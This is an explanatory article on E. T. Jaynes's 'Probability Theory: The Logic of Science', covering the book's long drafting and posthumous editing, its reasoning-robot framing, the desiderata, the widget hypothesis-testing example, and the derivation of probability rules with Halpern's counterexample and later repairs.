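# E. T. Jaynes's "Probability Theory: The Logic of Science" and its reasoning robot

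## What is the book, and why was it published unfinished?

*Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003) is a treatise on probability and scientific inference by the American physicist Edwin Thompson Jaynes (1922–1998). Jaynes worked on it for about forty years and left it incomplete. His former student G. Larry Bretthorst prepared the manuscript for print, and Cambridge University Press published it five years after Jaynes's death. Jaynes argues that the rules of probability, which most textbooks present as rules about coins, dice and "random variables", are the only consistent rules for reasoning of any kind from incomplete information. Deductive logic applies when the information is sufficient for certainty, but Jaynes thought that almost all real problems lack such information and therefore require probability theory. He calls the resulting system "extended logic" and presents it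 as the design of an imaginary robot that reasons by stated rules.

Jaynes came to probability theory from physics, and his book grew out of his teaching. According to *Edwin Thompson Jaynes* (2000), the Physics Today obituary by Bretthorst and two colleagues, he grew up in Iowa, worked on microwaves during the Second World War and took his doctorate at Princeton in 1950 under Eugene Wigner. He spent the next decade at Stanford and moved in 1960 to Washington University in St. Louis. In a late memoir, *A Backward Look to the Future*, he explained that he left Stanford because its policies rewarded research grants and neglected teaching. He taught at Washington University until a heart attack led him to retire in 1992, and he died on 30 April 1998. Physicists know him mainly for his 1957 derivation of statistical mechanics from the idea of incomplete information and for the Jaynes–Cummings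 model in quantum optics.

### Frequency and degree of belief

Statisticians have long disagreed about what a probability is. Frequentists define it as a long-run frequency in repeated trials, so saying that a coin has a probability of one half of landing heads means that heads will turn up in about half of a long series of tosses. Bayesians define it as the degree of belief that given information warrants, so they can assign a probability to any proposition (a statement that is either true or false), including one about a single event or a constant of nature.

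Jaynes regarded the second view as the older one. According to the review *Honesty in Inference* in American Scientist, he traced it to James Bernoulli in the late seventeenth century and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the early nineteenth, both of whom treated probability as an extension of logic. Critics including John Venn, George Boole and later R. A. Fisher attacked Laplace's interpretation, and frequentist methods, which Jaynes calls "orthodox", came to dominate the twentieth century.

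Both camps accept Bayes's theorem, which follows in two lines from the ordinary rules. Write P(H|D) for the probability of a hypothesis H given data D. The probability that H and D are both true equals P(D) × P(H|D), and it also equals P(H) × P(D|H). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(D) gives

P(H|D) = P(H) × P(D|H) / P(D).

Here P(H) is the prior probability, the probability of the hypothesis before one takes the data into account, and P(H|D) is the posterior probability, its probability afterwards. P(D|H), viewed as a function of the hypothesis, is the likelihood. Writing the same equation for "not H" and dividing one by the other removes P(D) and leaves the odds form:

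P(H|D) / P(not H|D) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(D|H) / P(D|not H)].

The odds on a hypothesis after seeing the data are the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the data are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose that one in ten of the old letters offered to an archive is a forgery, that 80% of forgeries lack a watermark, and that 5% of genuine letters lack one too. The overall probability that a letter has no watermark is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, so the probability that a letter without one is forged is 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64. It is quicker to use odds. The prior odds of forgery are 1 to 9, and a missing watermark is 16 times as probable for a forgery as for a genuine letter, so the posterior odds are 16 to 9, or 64%. If the archivist then notices a second, independent sign that is three times as common in forgeries as in genuine letters, the odds rise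 from 16 to 9 to 48 to 9, or about 84%.

A frequentist accepts all of this, because "one in ten" is a frequency among letters. But suppose the archive holds a single disputed will unlike anything else in its collection. Without similar cases to supply a prior, the frequentist declines to assign a probability to forgery and asks instead how often a given test would mislead over many uses. The Bayesian assigns a prior from whatever is known and continues the calculation. They disagree about where the prior comes from and whether it means anything.

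Bayesians are divided on that point too. Some treat the prior as a personal opinion that only has to cohere with their other opinions. The physicist Ralph Baierlein, in his 2004 review of *Probability Theory*, places Jaynes in an "objective degree-of-belief" school, which holds that the prior has to follow from the information by objective methods. Jaynes complains in his preface that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's standard axioms of probability contain no principles for this step, which he considered "fully half" of the theory scientists need.

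In the preface, Jaynes attacks frequentist methods, which he thought usable only in simple, idealized problems. He also concedes that Bayesian methods do not apply everywhere either, because they need a model and a set of hypotheses, which many scientific problems still lack. For those problems he recommends maximum entropy, the rule of choosing the distribution that fits what is known and assumes the least beyond it.

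### Forty years of drafts

Jaynes credited four authors with drawing him into probability theory. The first was the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, whose 1939 treatise changed how he saw the problems of theoretical physics. He then discovered the work of three others "in quick succession": the physicist R. T. Cox, who in 1946 derived the rules of probability from requirements of consistency; Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948; and the mathematician George Pólya, who published his study of plausible reasoning in 1954. Compared with their ideas, the current questions of physics seemed to Jaynes "only details of temporary interest". He dedicated the book to Jeffreys.

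Jaynes said he started writing the book in 1956, as notes for a series of lectures at Stanford on Pólya's work. Pólya had reduced common sense to simple qualitative conditions and shown that mathematicians rely on them when they guess at results they cannot yet prove. The conditions looked much like the rules of Bernoulli and Laplace, but Pólya thought the likeness was only qualitative. Jaynes believed that Cox's theorem turned the conditions into exact rules, and he meant the lectures to give Pólya's viewpoint that quantitative form.

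The Socony-Mobil Oil Company issued an early version in a series of colloquium lectures, in 1958 according to Jaynes's preface but in 1956 according to Bretthorst. Bretthorst gives his date both on his web page for a later typescript, *Probability Theory With Applications in Science and Engineering*, and in the *Bibliography* of Jaynes's papers that he maintained at Washington University, but these are not independent sources. He also dates the start of the work to as early as 1954, two years before the Stanford lectures. The 1958 date fits better with Jaynes's recollection that he took the lectures to other universities and laboratories only from 1957, but Jaynes was writing some forty years after the event.

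The little volume already held much of the later book. *Probability theory: The Logic of Science - a biased review*, a reader's comparison of the versions, describes five lectures on about 200 typed pages, with short versions of what became the chapters on plausible reasoning, the rules of probability, hypothesis testing, estimation and maximum entropy. In the reference list for his 1963 lectures, reprinted in Rosenkrantz's 1989 collection of his papers, Jaynes cited "Probability Theory in Science and Engineering" as a McGraw-Hill book "in press", but no such book came out.

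He kept lecturing from the notes until about 1970, adding to them each time, and by the mid-1970s he had a second chance to publish. Bretthorst reports that Jaynes then had a contract with a publisher and had nearly finished a print-quality typescript. The biased review dates this version to 1974 and says it was 446 pages long, with about 30 lectures planned in total. Bretthorst lists 24 and notes that Jaynes never wrote two of them, a first look at statistical mechanics and a treatment of continuous prior probabilities. Jaynes put the typescript aside and started converting the material for computer typesetting. Bretthorst did not know why Jaynes never published it, and learned that it existed only when he began completing the book.

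Jaynes's recollections suggest two explanations, though he does not connect either with the typescript himself. In the memoir he regretted listening to his critics and thought discouragement had delayed his contributions to probability theory by about a decade. In the preface he describes a text that kept growing, with the new material coming from his and his colleagues' research, rather than from teaching, from about 1970. The second explanation seems stronger. He kept adding to the manuscript for another twenty years, which he would hardly have done if he had lost heart, and finding new results would always have given him a reason to hold it back.

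According to the memoir, by the early 1990s Jaynes was "trying desperately to complete" the book while sending fragments to anyone interested. Some of these went online as "fragmentary editions", including those of June 1994 and March 1996. He dated his final preface July 1996. By then people had been reading the drafts for decades. The statistician Persi Diaconis, in *A Frequentist Does This, A Bayesian That* (2004), recalled finding the manuscript as a beginning graduate student and studying mimeographed and then electronic copies of it for more than 30 years. Free distribution ended when the book was published. A links page of the Schneider Lab attributes the removal of the online text to copyright issues with the publisher.

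### From thirty chapters to twenty-two

Both fragmentary editions open with a plan for 30 chapters and nine appendices, but the printed book has 22 chapters and three appendices. In Jaynes's detailed tables of contents, nearly all of the 18 chapters planned for Part A, on principles and elementary applications, have their sections listed, most with page numbers. Part B, on advanced applications, was still mostly a plan, with only titles for nine of its 12 chapters. Jaynes had not settled the subject of the last chapter, which is a matrix formulation of maximum entropy in the short table of contents and "Conclusions" in the long one.

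Only three chapters of Part B have sections listed. They cover physical measurements, model comparison and robustness, and communication theory, and they correspond to the last four chapters of the printed book, where model comparison and robustness have a chapter each. The book has no chapters on regression, time series, spectrum analysis, image reconstruction, antenna design or statistical mechanics, though other chapters touch on a few of these subjects. The three printed appendices are also the ones for which Jaynes had listed sections.

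Part I of the published book (Chapters 1 to 10) sets out the robot and its rules, then applies them to drawing balls from urns, testing hypotheses, estimating unknown quantities, the normal distribution and the physics of coin tossing. Part II (Chapters 11 to 22) covers assigning prior probabilities, decision theory, the paradoxes of probability and the failings Jaynes saw in orthodox statistics, then measurement, model comparison, outlying data and communication theory. The appendices cover rival systems of probability, mathematical style, and convolutions and cumulants.

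Part II is still titled "Advanced applications", although several of its chapters are theory and polemic. They fall in Part II because the dividing line moved from after Chapter 18 to after Chapter 10, a change made by the time of a draft of *Probability Theory* that carries Bretthorst's foreword of May 2002. The preface does not match the printed book either. In it Jaynes promises that Part 2 will consider the uses of maximum entropy in detail, including statistical mechanics, spectrum analysis and image reconstruction, but he died before writing those chapters.

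### Bretthorst's editing

Before he died, Jaynes asked Bretthorst to finish the book and publish it. In the 2000 obituary, which he signed, Bretthorst called the manuscript "nearly complete", but in his foreword he acknowledged that most of the later chapters were missing or incomplete and that some of the early ones had gaps. He published the book without the missing parts because writing them himself would have produced "a Jaynes–Bretthorst hybrid", in which no reader could tell whose work was whose.

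Jaynes had left the note "much more coming" in many places. Bretthorst thought these notes ugly and replaced them with exercises labeled "Editor's", so that readers could supply the missing passages by solving them. Jaynes had also wanted to include computer programs for some of the calculations. Many could not be found, and the rest, Bretthorst writes, were in "a particularly obscure form of BASIC ...". He dropped them and pointed readers to other software where they would need it.

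Bretthorst had to track down many of the references, because Jaynes had often left only a surname and a date. This was usually enough to find one or more probable sources. When Bretthorst could not tell which of several sources Jaynes meant, he listed them all. He deleted citations that were too vague to yield a good candidate, and judged that this did no harm.

Reviewers in 2004 were mostly grateful to Bretthorst. Baierlein thought he had "done a fine job", and Diaconis thanked him for "cobbling together" the manuscript with the pieces Jaynes had meant to add. Diaconis noticed that the text breaks off abruptly in a few places, such as on page 530, but did not find this distracting. Page 530 is in Chapter 17, on the pathology of orthodox statistics. The chapter's sections had no page numbers in either fragmentary edition, so the roughness there probably goes back to Jaynes.

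Bretthorst could arguably also have edited more boldly. The biased review describes the text as less complete in Part II. For example, Jaynes favours explaining the normal distribution as the one with maximum entropy for a given mean and variance, yet as far as the reviewer can tell he never derives this, although the derivation is easy with the tools of Chapter 11. A few added pages would have filled the gap. Bretthorst worried about producing a hybrid, but he could have marked those pages as his own, as he had done by labelling the exercises. That worry applies more strongly to whole new chapters. Jaynes admitted that the book had too few worked numerical examples, and the preface refers readers to three other books for them, including Bretthorst's own *Bayesian Spectrum Analysis and Parameter Estimation* (1988).

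## What is the reasoning robot, and how does it weigh evidence?

The first chapter opens with a policeman walking down an empty street at night. He hears a burglar alarm, sees a jewelry store with a broken window, and watches a masked man crawl out through it with a bag of expensive jewelry. He concludes at once that the man is dishonest. Jaynes points out that his conclusion is not a deduction, because there could be an innocent explanation. Perhaps the man owns the store and was walking home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window. In that case he was only protecting his own property.

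Deduction from "if A, then B" takes two forms: A is true, so B is true; or B is false, so A is false. Where neither is available, people fall back on weaker arguments. Jaynes describes three of these "weak syllogisms", which he had found in Pólya:

- A implies B, and B turns out to be true, so A becomes more plausible.
- A implies B, and A turns out to be false, so B becomes less plausible.
- A makes B more plausible, and B turns out to be true, so A becomes more plausible.

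For the first pattern, let A be "it will start raining by 10 a.m." and B be "the sky will cloud over before then". Clouds at 9:45 are a reason to change one's plans, though they do not prove that rain is coming. The inference rests on the premise that rain implies clouds, which is certain, whereas clouds do not always bring rain. This connection is logical rather than causal, since rain at 10 cannot cause clouds at 9:45.

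The policeman uses the third pattern. His conclusion is almost as secure as a deduction, even though this pattern looks like the weakest of them because dishonest men do not usually climb out of shop windows. The form of the argument therefore gives only the direction in which a plausibility moves. How far it moves depends partly on past experience. If every policeman met such a scene several times a night, and the man always proved innocent, Jaynes thinks policemen would soon learn to ignore it. He wanted a theory for calculating how far a given piece of evidence should move a given belief.

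### Why a robot?

Jaynes started from human reasoning in an early paper, *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?*, which he wrote at Stanford in the late 1950s and which was published in 1988. The abstract, which does not mention a machine, begins with the observation that the human brain reasons plausibly "in a fairly definite way". Jaynes then claims that only one set of rules for doing so is both consistent and in qualitative agreement with common sense.

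Jaynes asks how to build a machine that would do useful plausible reasoning by clearly defined rules. He uses a machine instead of the human brain because his subject is the normative principles of logic, meaning how one ought to reason, and he doesn't want to reproduce the inconsistencies of human brains. He also thinks that discussion of how people really think, which he calls "charged with emotion and grotesque misunderstandings", leads to disputes that nobody can yet settle and that don't matter for his purpose. He and the reader design the robot's brain together. They may require of it anything they would want in a human brain, provided that a rational person who discovered they were violating the requirement would wish to change their thinking.

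Jaynes invites readers to reject the robot and design another if they find no resemblance between its reasoning and their own. If they instead come to trust it, he writes, that will be "an accomplishment of the theory, not a premise".

Because the robot is a design for reasoning well, evidence that people reason badly does not count against it. When a critic complained that Bayesian inference could not represent common sense because people often reason differently, Jaynes replied in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) that they do, and that Bayesian methods would have corrected their errors. But he did not remove psychology altogether, because an idealized form of common sense remains the standard by which the reader accepts or rejects the robot. He also thought the theory explained a good deal about real minds. In the book's preface, he writes that the theory reproduces aspects of human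 mental activity "in surprising and even disturbing detail", such as public debates that drive people further apart.

Two people who both reason correctly can move in opposite directions after hearing the same announcement if they have different prior information about the speaker. Suppose two viewers each give a probability of one half to the claim that a certain drug is unsafe, and an expert then announces on television that it is. The first viewer thinks the expert would say so with probability 0.9 if the drug were unsafe and 0.1 if it were safe, so this viewer's probability that the drug is unsafe rises to 0.9. The second viewer suspects that a rival company is paying the expert to attack good products and thinks the expert would say so with probability 0.4 if the drug were unsafe and 0.8 if it were safe, so this viewer's probability falls to one third.

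### The desiderata

The robot reasons about propositions, each of which must have a clear meaning and be either true or false, even if nobody can find out which. One example is "Beethoven and Berlioz never met." Their lives overlapped by 24 years, and it is probably too late to check whether they met, but Jaynes doubted it because Berlioz's memoirs do not mention a meeting. Jaynes also believed that "Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than that of Berlioz," but that claim does not meet the robot's requirements.

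The robot gives each proposition a plausibility that depends on what else it has been told. A|B is the plausibility of A given that B is true, and A|BC is its plausibility given that both B and C are true. Jaynes left A|BC undefined when B and C contradict each other, because he saw no correct answer in that case.

He then sets out the design requirements. He calls them desiderata rather than axioms because they state goals and do not assert that anything is true. In substance they are:

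- (I) The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
- (II) Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense.
- (IIIa) If the robot can reach a conclusion by more than one route, every route must give the same result.
- (IIIb) The robot uses all the evidence it has that bears on a question. It may not arbitrarily ignore some of it and reason from the rest.
- (IIIc) The robot represents equivalent states of knowledge by equivalent plausibilities. If it knows the same things in two problems, except perhaps for how the propositions are labeled, it must assign the same plausibilities in both.

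Jaynes considers the first requirement "practically forced on us", because a machine has to store a plausibility as some physical quantity, such as a voltage or a binary number. He adds the conventions that a greater plausibility gets a larger number and that an infinitesimally greater plausibility gets an infinitesimally larger number. He wants to find out whether a robot's plausibilities could have a unique numerical measure without contradiction, and he does not claim that plausibilities in human minds have one.

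The common-sense requirement (II) constrains only the direction in which plausibilities change, not the size of the change. Suppose a new forecast makes rain more plausible but does not change how plausible it is that a match will be canceled if it rains. Then "it will rain and the match will be canceled" cannot become less plausible, and "it will not rain" must become less plausible.

The three parts of (III) define what Jaynes means by consistency. He describes (I), (II) and (IIIa) as "structural" requirements on the inner workings of the robot's brain. They constrain how the robot derives some plausibilities from others. He describes (IIIb) and (IIIc) as "interface" conditions on how the robot's behavior relates to the outer world. These constrain what it starts from.

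Much of Jaynes's quarrel with orthodox statistics depends on (IIIb), though it looks like simple honesty. A draft of Chapter 4, *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), explains that the robot always has some information besides the data of the current problem, including all its experience since it left the factory. Under (IIIb) it can't discard this information, so it must start every problem with prior probabilities. Jaynes writes there that humans who ignored yesterday's knowledge in today's problems could never know more than they can learn in one day.

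Students were usually surprised that the list of conditions ends there. Jaynes devotes Chapter 2 to proving that a robot that meets them must follow the rules of probability.

### The widget test

If the robot's plausibilities are probabilities, it can calculate how much each weak syllogism should change them. When A implies B, the probability of B given A is 1, and Bayes's theorem reduces to P(A|B) = P(A)/P(B), so learning B raises the probability of A less when B was already likely. Rain implies clouds, for example. If rain has a probability of 0.2 and clouds 0.4, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.5. In a place where clouds have a probability of 0.8, seeing them raises it only to 0.25.

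Chapter 4 applies the same reasoning to a quality control problem that Jaynes adapted from the statistician I. J. Good. A factory has eleven machines that make widgets. In ten of the machines' output, one widget in six is defective, and in the eleventh's, one in three. Each machine's widgets go into a separate, unlabeled box. Someone picks a box and tests a few widgets from it. Let A be the proposition that the box came from the bad machine and B that it came from one of the others.

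The robot first needs a prior probability. It has no information that distinguishes one box from another, so swapping their labels would not change its state of knowledge. By (IIIc) it must treat the eleven machines alike, which gives A a probability of 1/11 and odds of 1 to 10. This is the principle of indifference. The number of machines matters only for setting these odds, so the rest of the calculation would be the same for a single machine if past experience with it gave the same odds.

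Jaynes measures the weight of evidence in decibels, defined as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 decibels, odds of 10 to 1 are 10, and odds of 100 to 1 are 20. Logarithms let the robot add where it would otherwise multiply. Jaynes had started to rewrite the chapter in natural logarithms, which look neater in equations, but found that he could not interpret the results without converting them back. He also suggests in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, based only on introspection, that one decibel is about the smallest change in plausibility that people can perceive, just as it is roughly the smallest change in loudness they can hear.

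A starts at −10 decibels. A bad widget is twice as probable under A as under B (1/3 against 1/6), so each one adds 10 × log 2, or 3.01 decibels. A good widget has a probability of 2/3 under A and 5/6 under B, a ratio of 0.8, so each one subtracts 0.97. These figures assume a box so large that removing a few widgets does not noticeably change the proportions in it. After b bad and g good widgets the evidence for A is

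−10 + 3.01b − 0.97g.

If five of the first twelve widgets are bad, the evidence for A is −1.7 decibels, which is a probability of about 0.40. This is up from 0.09, but the box is still more likely to be a good one. Over a long series of tests, the evidence for A rises if more than about 24% of the widgets are bad and falls if fewer are.

The robot also needs a rule for when to stop testing. Probability theory alone cannot supply one, because the right rule depends on how much further tests cost and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In Jaynes's example, the robot rejects the box if the evidence for A rises above 0 decibels, accepts it if the evidence falls to −13, where the box is at least 95% likely to be good, and otherwise tests another widget.

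Now suppose the robot tests fifty widgets and all are bad. The formula puts A at about +140 decibels, which makes it practically certain that a third of the widgets in the box are defective, but nobody would believe this. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* compares the robot to a four-year-old who accepts whatever adults say. Its designers told it that there were only two possibilities, when ideally they should have told it that "some unreliable human" had said so.

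Jaynes's remedy is to add a third hypothesis, C, that something went completely wrong with the machine and 99% of its widgets are defective. He gives C a prior probability of one in a million. If every widget turns out to be bad, the probabilities change as follows:

| Bad widgets in a row | A (1/3 defective) | B (1/6 defective) | C (99% defective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.000001 |
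| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.0004 | 0.84 |

For the first few tests C makes no difference, and A gains on B as before. A peaks after seven bad widgets and declines with the eighth, although the eighth is the same kind of evidence, because the main alternative to A has changed. A bad widget raises A by 3 decibels relative to B but lowers it by 4.7 relative to C. By the eighth test B has fallen below C, so the robot is now comparing A mostly with C. Jaynes likens C to a fire extinguisher, which does nothing until someone needs it. How a piece of evidence affects a hypothesis therefore depends on which alternatives are still plausible, and the simple running total works only for two hypotheses.

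Because of this reversal, a robot told to accept A once the evidence for it passed 6 decibels would stop after the sixth bad widget and never discover its mistake. Jaynes replies that any test that stops might have given the opposite result if it had continued, but that a high threshold makes this very improbable. In his example, A never gets above 10 decibels, so a robot that required 20 would continue and accept C after fifteen bad widgets.

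However, the robot can doubt a hypothesis only by comparing it with alternatives that someone has supplied. A single good widget lowers the evidence for C relative to A by 18 decibels, and it takes almost four bad ones to offset that, so in the long run the robot will prefer C to A only if more than about 79% of the widgets are bad. Suppose that 35 of 50 are bad. That is twice as many as A predicts, but C fits the data far worse, and the robot ends up favoring A by more than a hundred million to one. Jaynes saw the problem and set an exercise on it. He also shows how to replace the three hypotheses with a continuous range of defective fractions from 0 to 1. Starting from a uniform prior, the robot would then find 70% the most probable value. This fixes the problem here, but a person still has to supply the wider range.

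### Jaynes on thinking machines

The robot is imaginary, but Jaynes also considered whether real machines could think. In 1948 he attended a talk on computers at Princeton by the mathematician John von Neumann, where someone objected that a mere machine cannot really think. Von Neumann answered that if the questioner told him precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did it. Jaynes concluded that the only real obstacle to building thinking machines is that people do not know exactly what thinking consists of. To those who cited Gödel's theorem or uncomputable problems, he replied that the human brain exists and can think. That reply is persuasive if the brain is a machine, which Jaynes takes for granted, but it does not show that anyone will find a description of thinking precise enough to build from.

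Jaynes expected his theory to supply part of such a description. People can use common sense to choose between two very different hypotheses, but with 10,000 observations and 100 similar hypotheses they need a computer and a theory for programming it. In that sense he calls the robot "quite literally real". Computers already carried out almost every nontrivial probability calculation, and whoever wrote the program was designing part of a robot's brain, knowingly or not. He thought very few of these programs met his desiderata.

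In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes gives the example of artificial intelligence programs from the 1980s that attached a "confidence factor" from 0 to 100 to each proposition. One of them, GURU, let its user choose among seven rules for combining two factors into one. Averaging, one of the popular rules, violates (IIIa). Take three propositions with factors of 80, 60 and 20. Averaging the first two and then bringing in the third gives 45, but starting with the last two gives 60. Two other popular rules, taking the minimum or the product, give the same result either way. But Jaynes also objects that none of the rules accounts for how one proposition bears on another. For example, learning that a patient has been exercising rather than resting should change one's confidence that the patient's temperature is high.

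Artificial intelligence researchers were trying to make machines understand what propositions mean, a problem Jaynes thought his approach largely avoided. According to *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, the robot needs only a model, the data, and a coded list of propositions with their prior probabilities. This is true of the widget test, but only because a person has already turned a warehouse full of boxes into such a list.

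Jaynes acknowledges that the robot reproduces only a small part of human thinking. It judges propositions only by how plausible they are, while people also judge whether they are desirable, important, amusing or morally right. Jaynes calls these judgments the "coordinates" of a state of mind. A statement about the refractive index of water produces a state of mind with very few coordinates, while the news that your mother-in-law has wrecked your new car produces one with many. He hopes that someone will develop a theory with more coordinates, which might have an importance "beyond our present ability to imagine", but his own theory uses only plausibility.

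Jaynes saw the missing coordinates as an advantage for many purposes. He argued that computers are "safer agents than men for carrying out certain tasks" because they do not get confused by emotion, bored by long problems, or driven by hidden motives opposed to their users' own. He was referring to the programs of his day, and the chapter gives no warning about intelligent machines. He comes closest to one in the draft of Chapter 4, where he explains why he would usually prefer the childlike robot to one that becomes skeptical by itself. He writes that a robot that began to doubt its users uncontrollably would be "dangerous", because they might be telling it something startling, important and true. He also thought that people should supply the hypotheses. When a critic complained that Bayesian methods do not create any, he answered that it is up to people to choose the problem, and he doubted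 that anyone would want it otherwise.

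## Do the robot's design requirements force it to use probability?

Jaynes begins Chapter 2 with the word "and". The robot knows C and wants AB|C, the plausibility that A and B are both true. It can first judge how plausible B is, which is B|C, and then how plausible A would be if B were true, which is A|BC. It needs nothing else, because if B is false then AB is false whatever A may be. So AB|C must be some function F of those two numbers:

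AB|C = F(B|C, A|BC).

The simpler inputs A|C and B|C are not enough to determine how plausible it is that A and B are both true. The next person you meet could easily have blue eyes and could easily have black hair, and having both is fairly plausible. That person could also easily have a blue left eye or a brown right eye, but almost nobody has both. A rule based only on the separate plausibilities would have to treat the two cases alike. Jaynes credits Myron Tribus with checking all eleven possible choices of inputs. Only B|C with A|BC, and the same pair with A and B exchanged, never violated common sense.

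### The product rule

Common sense (II) requires F to be continuous and to increase with each input, unless the other input stands for impossibility. Consistency (IIIa) then restricts F much further. With three propositions, the robot can combine the first two plausibilities and then bring in the third, or combine the last two and then bring in the first. Both routes must give the same result:

F[F(x, y), z] = F[x, F(y, z)].

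Averaging fails this test, as the confidence factors in GURU showed. Multiplying passes: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give 0.064 either way.

Taking the minimum also passes, since it gives 0.2 by both routes, but (II) excludes it. Suppose rain has a plausibility of 0.2, and the plausibility that a match will be canceled if it rains rises from 0.4 to 0.8. "It will rain and the match will be canceled" should become more plausible, but the minimum stays at 0.2. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) shows that if F is only required not to decrease, similar axioms also allow possibility theory, a rival system that uses the minimum where probability theory uses the product.

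A robot could also store logarithms and add them, but that is just multiplication on another scale. Cox proved that the same is true of every acceptable F. There is always an increasing function w that turns the rule into a product:

w(AB|C) = w(B|C) × w(A|BC).

If A is certain, AB is exactly as plausible as B, so w must be 1 for certainty. By a similar argument, w can be 0 for impossibility. Jaynes gives Cox's proof, which assumes that F is differentiable. The mathematician János Aczél removed that assumption in 1966, but his proof is eleven pages long.

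### The sum rule

The plausibility of not-A must depend on the plausibility of A and fall as it rises. If A has the value x on the w scale, call the value of not-A S(x). The robot can calculate w(AB|C) by way of A and "A but not B", or by way of B and "B but not A". To find out what this requires of S, Jaynes chooses B so that not-B is the same as AD, where D is any new proposition. With x and y as the values of A and B, the two routes then agree only if

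x S[S(y)/x] = y S[S(x)/y].

The solutions that fit the end points are S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), where m is any positive number. If m is 2, for example, a proposition with the value 0.6 has a negation with the value 0.8. These do not add up to 1, but their squares, 0.36 and 0.64, do. The product rule still holds after squaring, so the robot may as well use the squares. In general p = w^m obeys both of the standard rules:

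p(AB|C) = p(B|C) × p(A|BC)

p(A|C) + p(not-A|C) = 1.

These two are enough, because "or" can be expressed using "and" and "not". Jaynes proves as a theorem that the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives add, which textbooks usually take as an axiom.

The product rule also explains why the policeman's weak-looking syllogism was so convincing. It gives p(A|BC) = p(A|C) × p(B|AC)/p(B|C). Since p(B|AC) cannot exceed 1, learning B can make A many times more probable only if p(B|C) was small. It was small in the policeman's case because innocent men hardly ever climb out of jewelers' windows in masks.

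### Where the starting numbers come from

The two rules relate probabilities to one another but do not provide any to start from. Jaynes gets the starting values from (IIIc). Suppose that exactly one of n propositions is true, and that the robot's information does not distinguish between the first two, A1 and A2. If we swap their labels, the proposition formerly called A1 is now called A2, and it must keep its probability because it is the same proposition. But the robot's state of knowledge, labels included, is also the same as before, so by (IIIc) whatever is now called A2 must have the probability that A2 had before. A1 and A2 are therefore equally probable. If the robot's information does not distinguish between any of the n propositions, the same argument gives each a probability of 1/n. This is the principle of indifference, which the robot used in the widget test. For example, if an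 urn holds ten balls that differ only in number and color, and three are black, the probability of drawing a black one is 3/10.

Jaynes thinks this result also removes an apparent freedom in the theory, the choice of scale for the original plausibilities. The information fixes the value of p but not the value of A|C, so robots with different internal scales would reach the same conclusions. He compares p to the Kelvin temperature scale, which physicists prefer because their laws are simplest in it. He starts calling p a probability only at this point.

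The swapping argument gives no numbers when the information distinguishes between the possibilities. Jaynes calls the general task of turning information into probabilities "open-ended", and his main other tool for it is maximum entropy. Two robots that started from different numbers could both obey the product and sum rules and still disagree about everything that is not certain.

### Halpern's counterexample

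The derivation has a gap because it needs the equation for F to hold for every x, y and z, but consistency guarantees it only for triples of values that the robot could assign as the plausibilities of C, of B given C, and of A given B and C. If the robot considers only finitely many propositions, there are only finitely many such triples, and the equation may fail for all other values.

Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, which first appeared in 1996, built a case where this happens. It has twelve possible cases in four groups of three, and each case has a weight. Within each group, F must combine the second and third columns below to give the fourth:

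| Weights | First case, given the first two | First two, given all three | First case, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | slightly under 3/19 |

Ordinary probability would put 3/19 in the last cell, but Halpern lowers it by a tiny amount. As a result, combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives different results depending on which pair is joined first. Joining the first two gives 3/11 (first row), and joining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 (third row). Joining the last two gives 5/19 (second row), and joining 3/5 with that gives slightly less than 3/19 (fourth row). F therefore violates the equation. But no chain of propositions among the twelve cases has those three plausibilities in succession, so a robot using this F never gets two answers to one question. F is also smooth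 and increasing, the plausibility of not-A is 1 minus that of A, and no change of scale turns the system into probability theory.

Halpern names Jaynes among those who did not check this step. Jaynes makes the same assumption openly when he derives the sum rule. "The proposition D is arbitrary," he writes, and he concludes that its plausibility can take every value from 0 to 1. But twelve cases give only 4,096 different propositions, too few for their plausibilities to cover that whole range. In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), Terenin and Draper conclude that his proof "as written is incorrect" and point out that it conflicts with his own policy of starting every problem from a finite set of propositions.

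Nobody would want to build Halpern's robot, but it satisfies the desiderata as Jaynes states them without using probability. This contradicts his claim that they leave no alternative.

### Repairs

The usual repair is to assume that the values are available. In 1994 the logician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof on the assumption that, for every triple of values, some chain of propositions comes arbitrarily close to it. This assumption requires infinitely many propositions, and Paris did not find it very appealing. Halpern surveyed such assumptions in a follow-up, *Cox's theorem revisited* (1999), and judged them "rather strong and, arguably, not natural".

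Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, makes the assumption easier to accept by applying it to all the problems the robot might face rather than to each problem separately. Ordinary logic applies to any subject, so an extension of it should too, and it should at least be able to handle three unrelated propositions with any combination of plausibilities. Terenin and Draper object that proofs of this kind do not cover even the roll of two dice. The objection is fair to Paris, whose condition applies within one problem, but seems weaker against Van Horn, because a universal robot must use the same F for the dice as for every other problem. Jaynes wanted "general principles of inference once and for all", so universality is close to what he meant. It does narrow the theorem to general-purpose reasoners, so a device built only for Halpern's twelve cases would not have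 to use probability.

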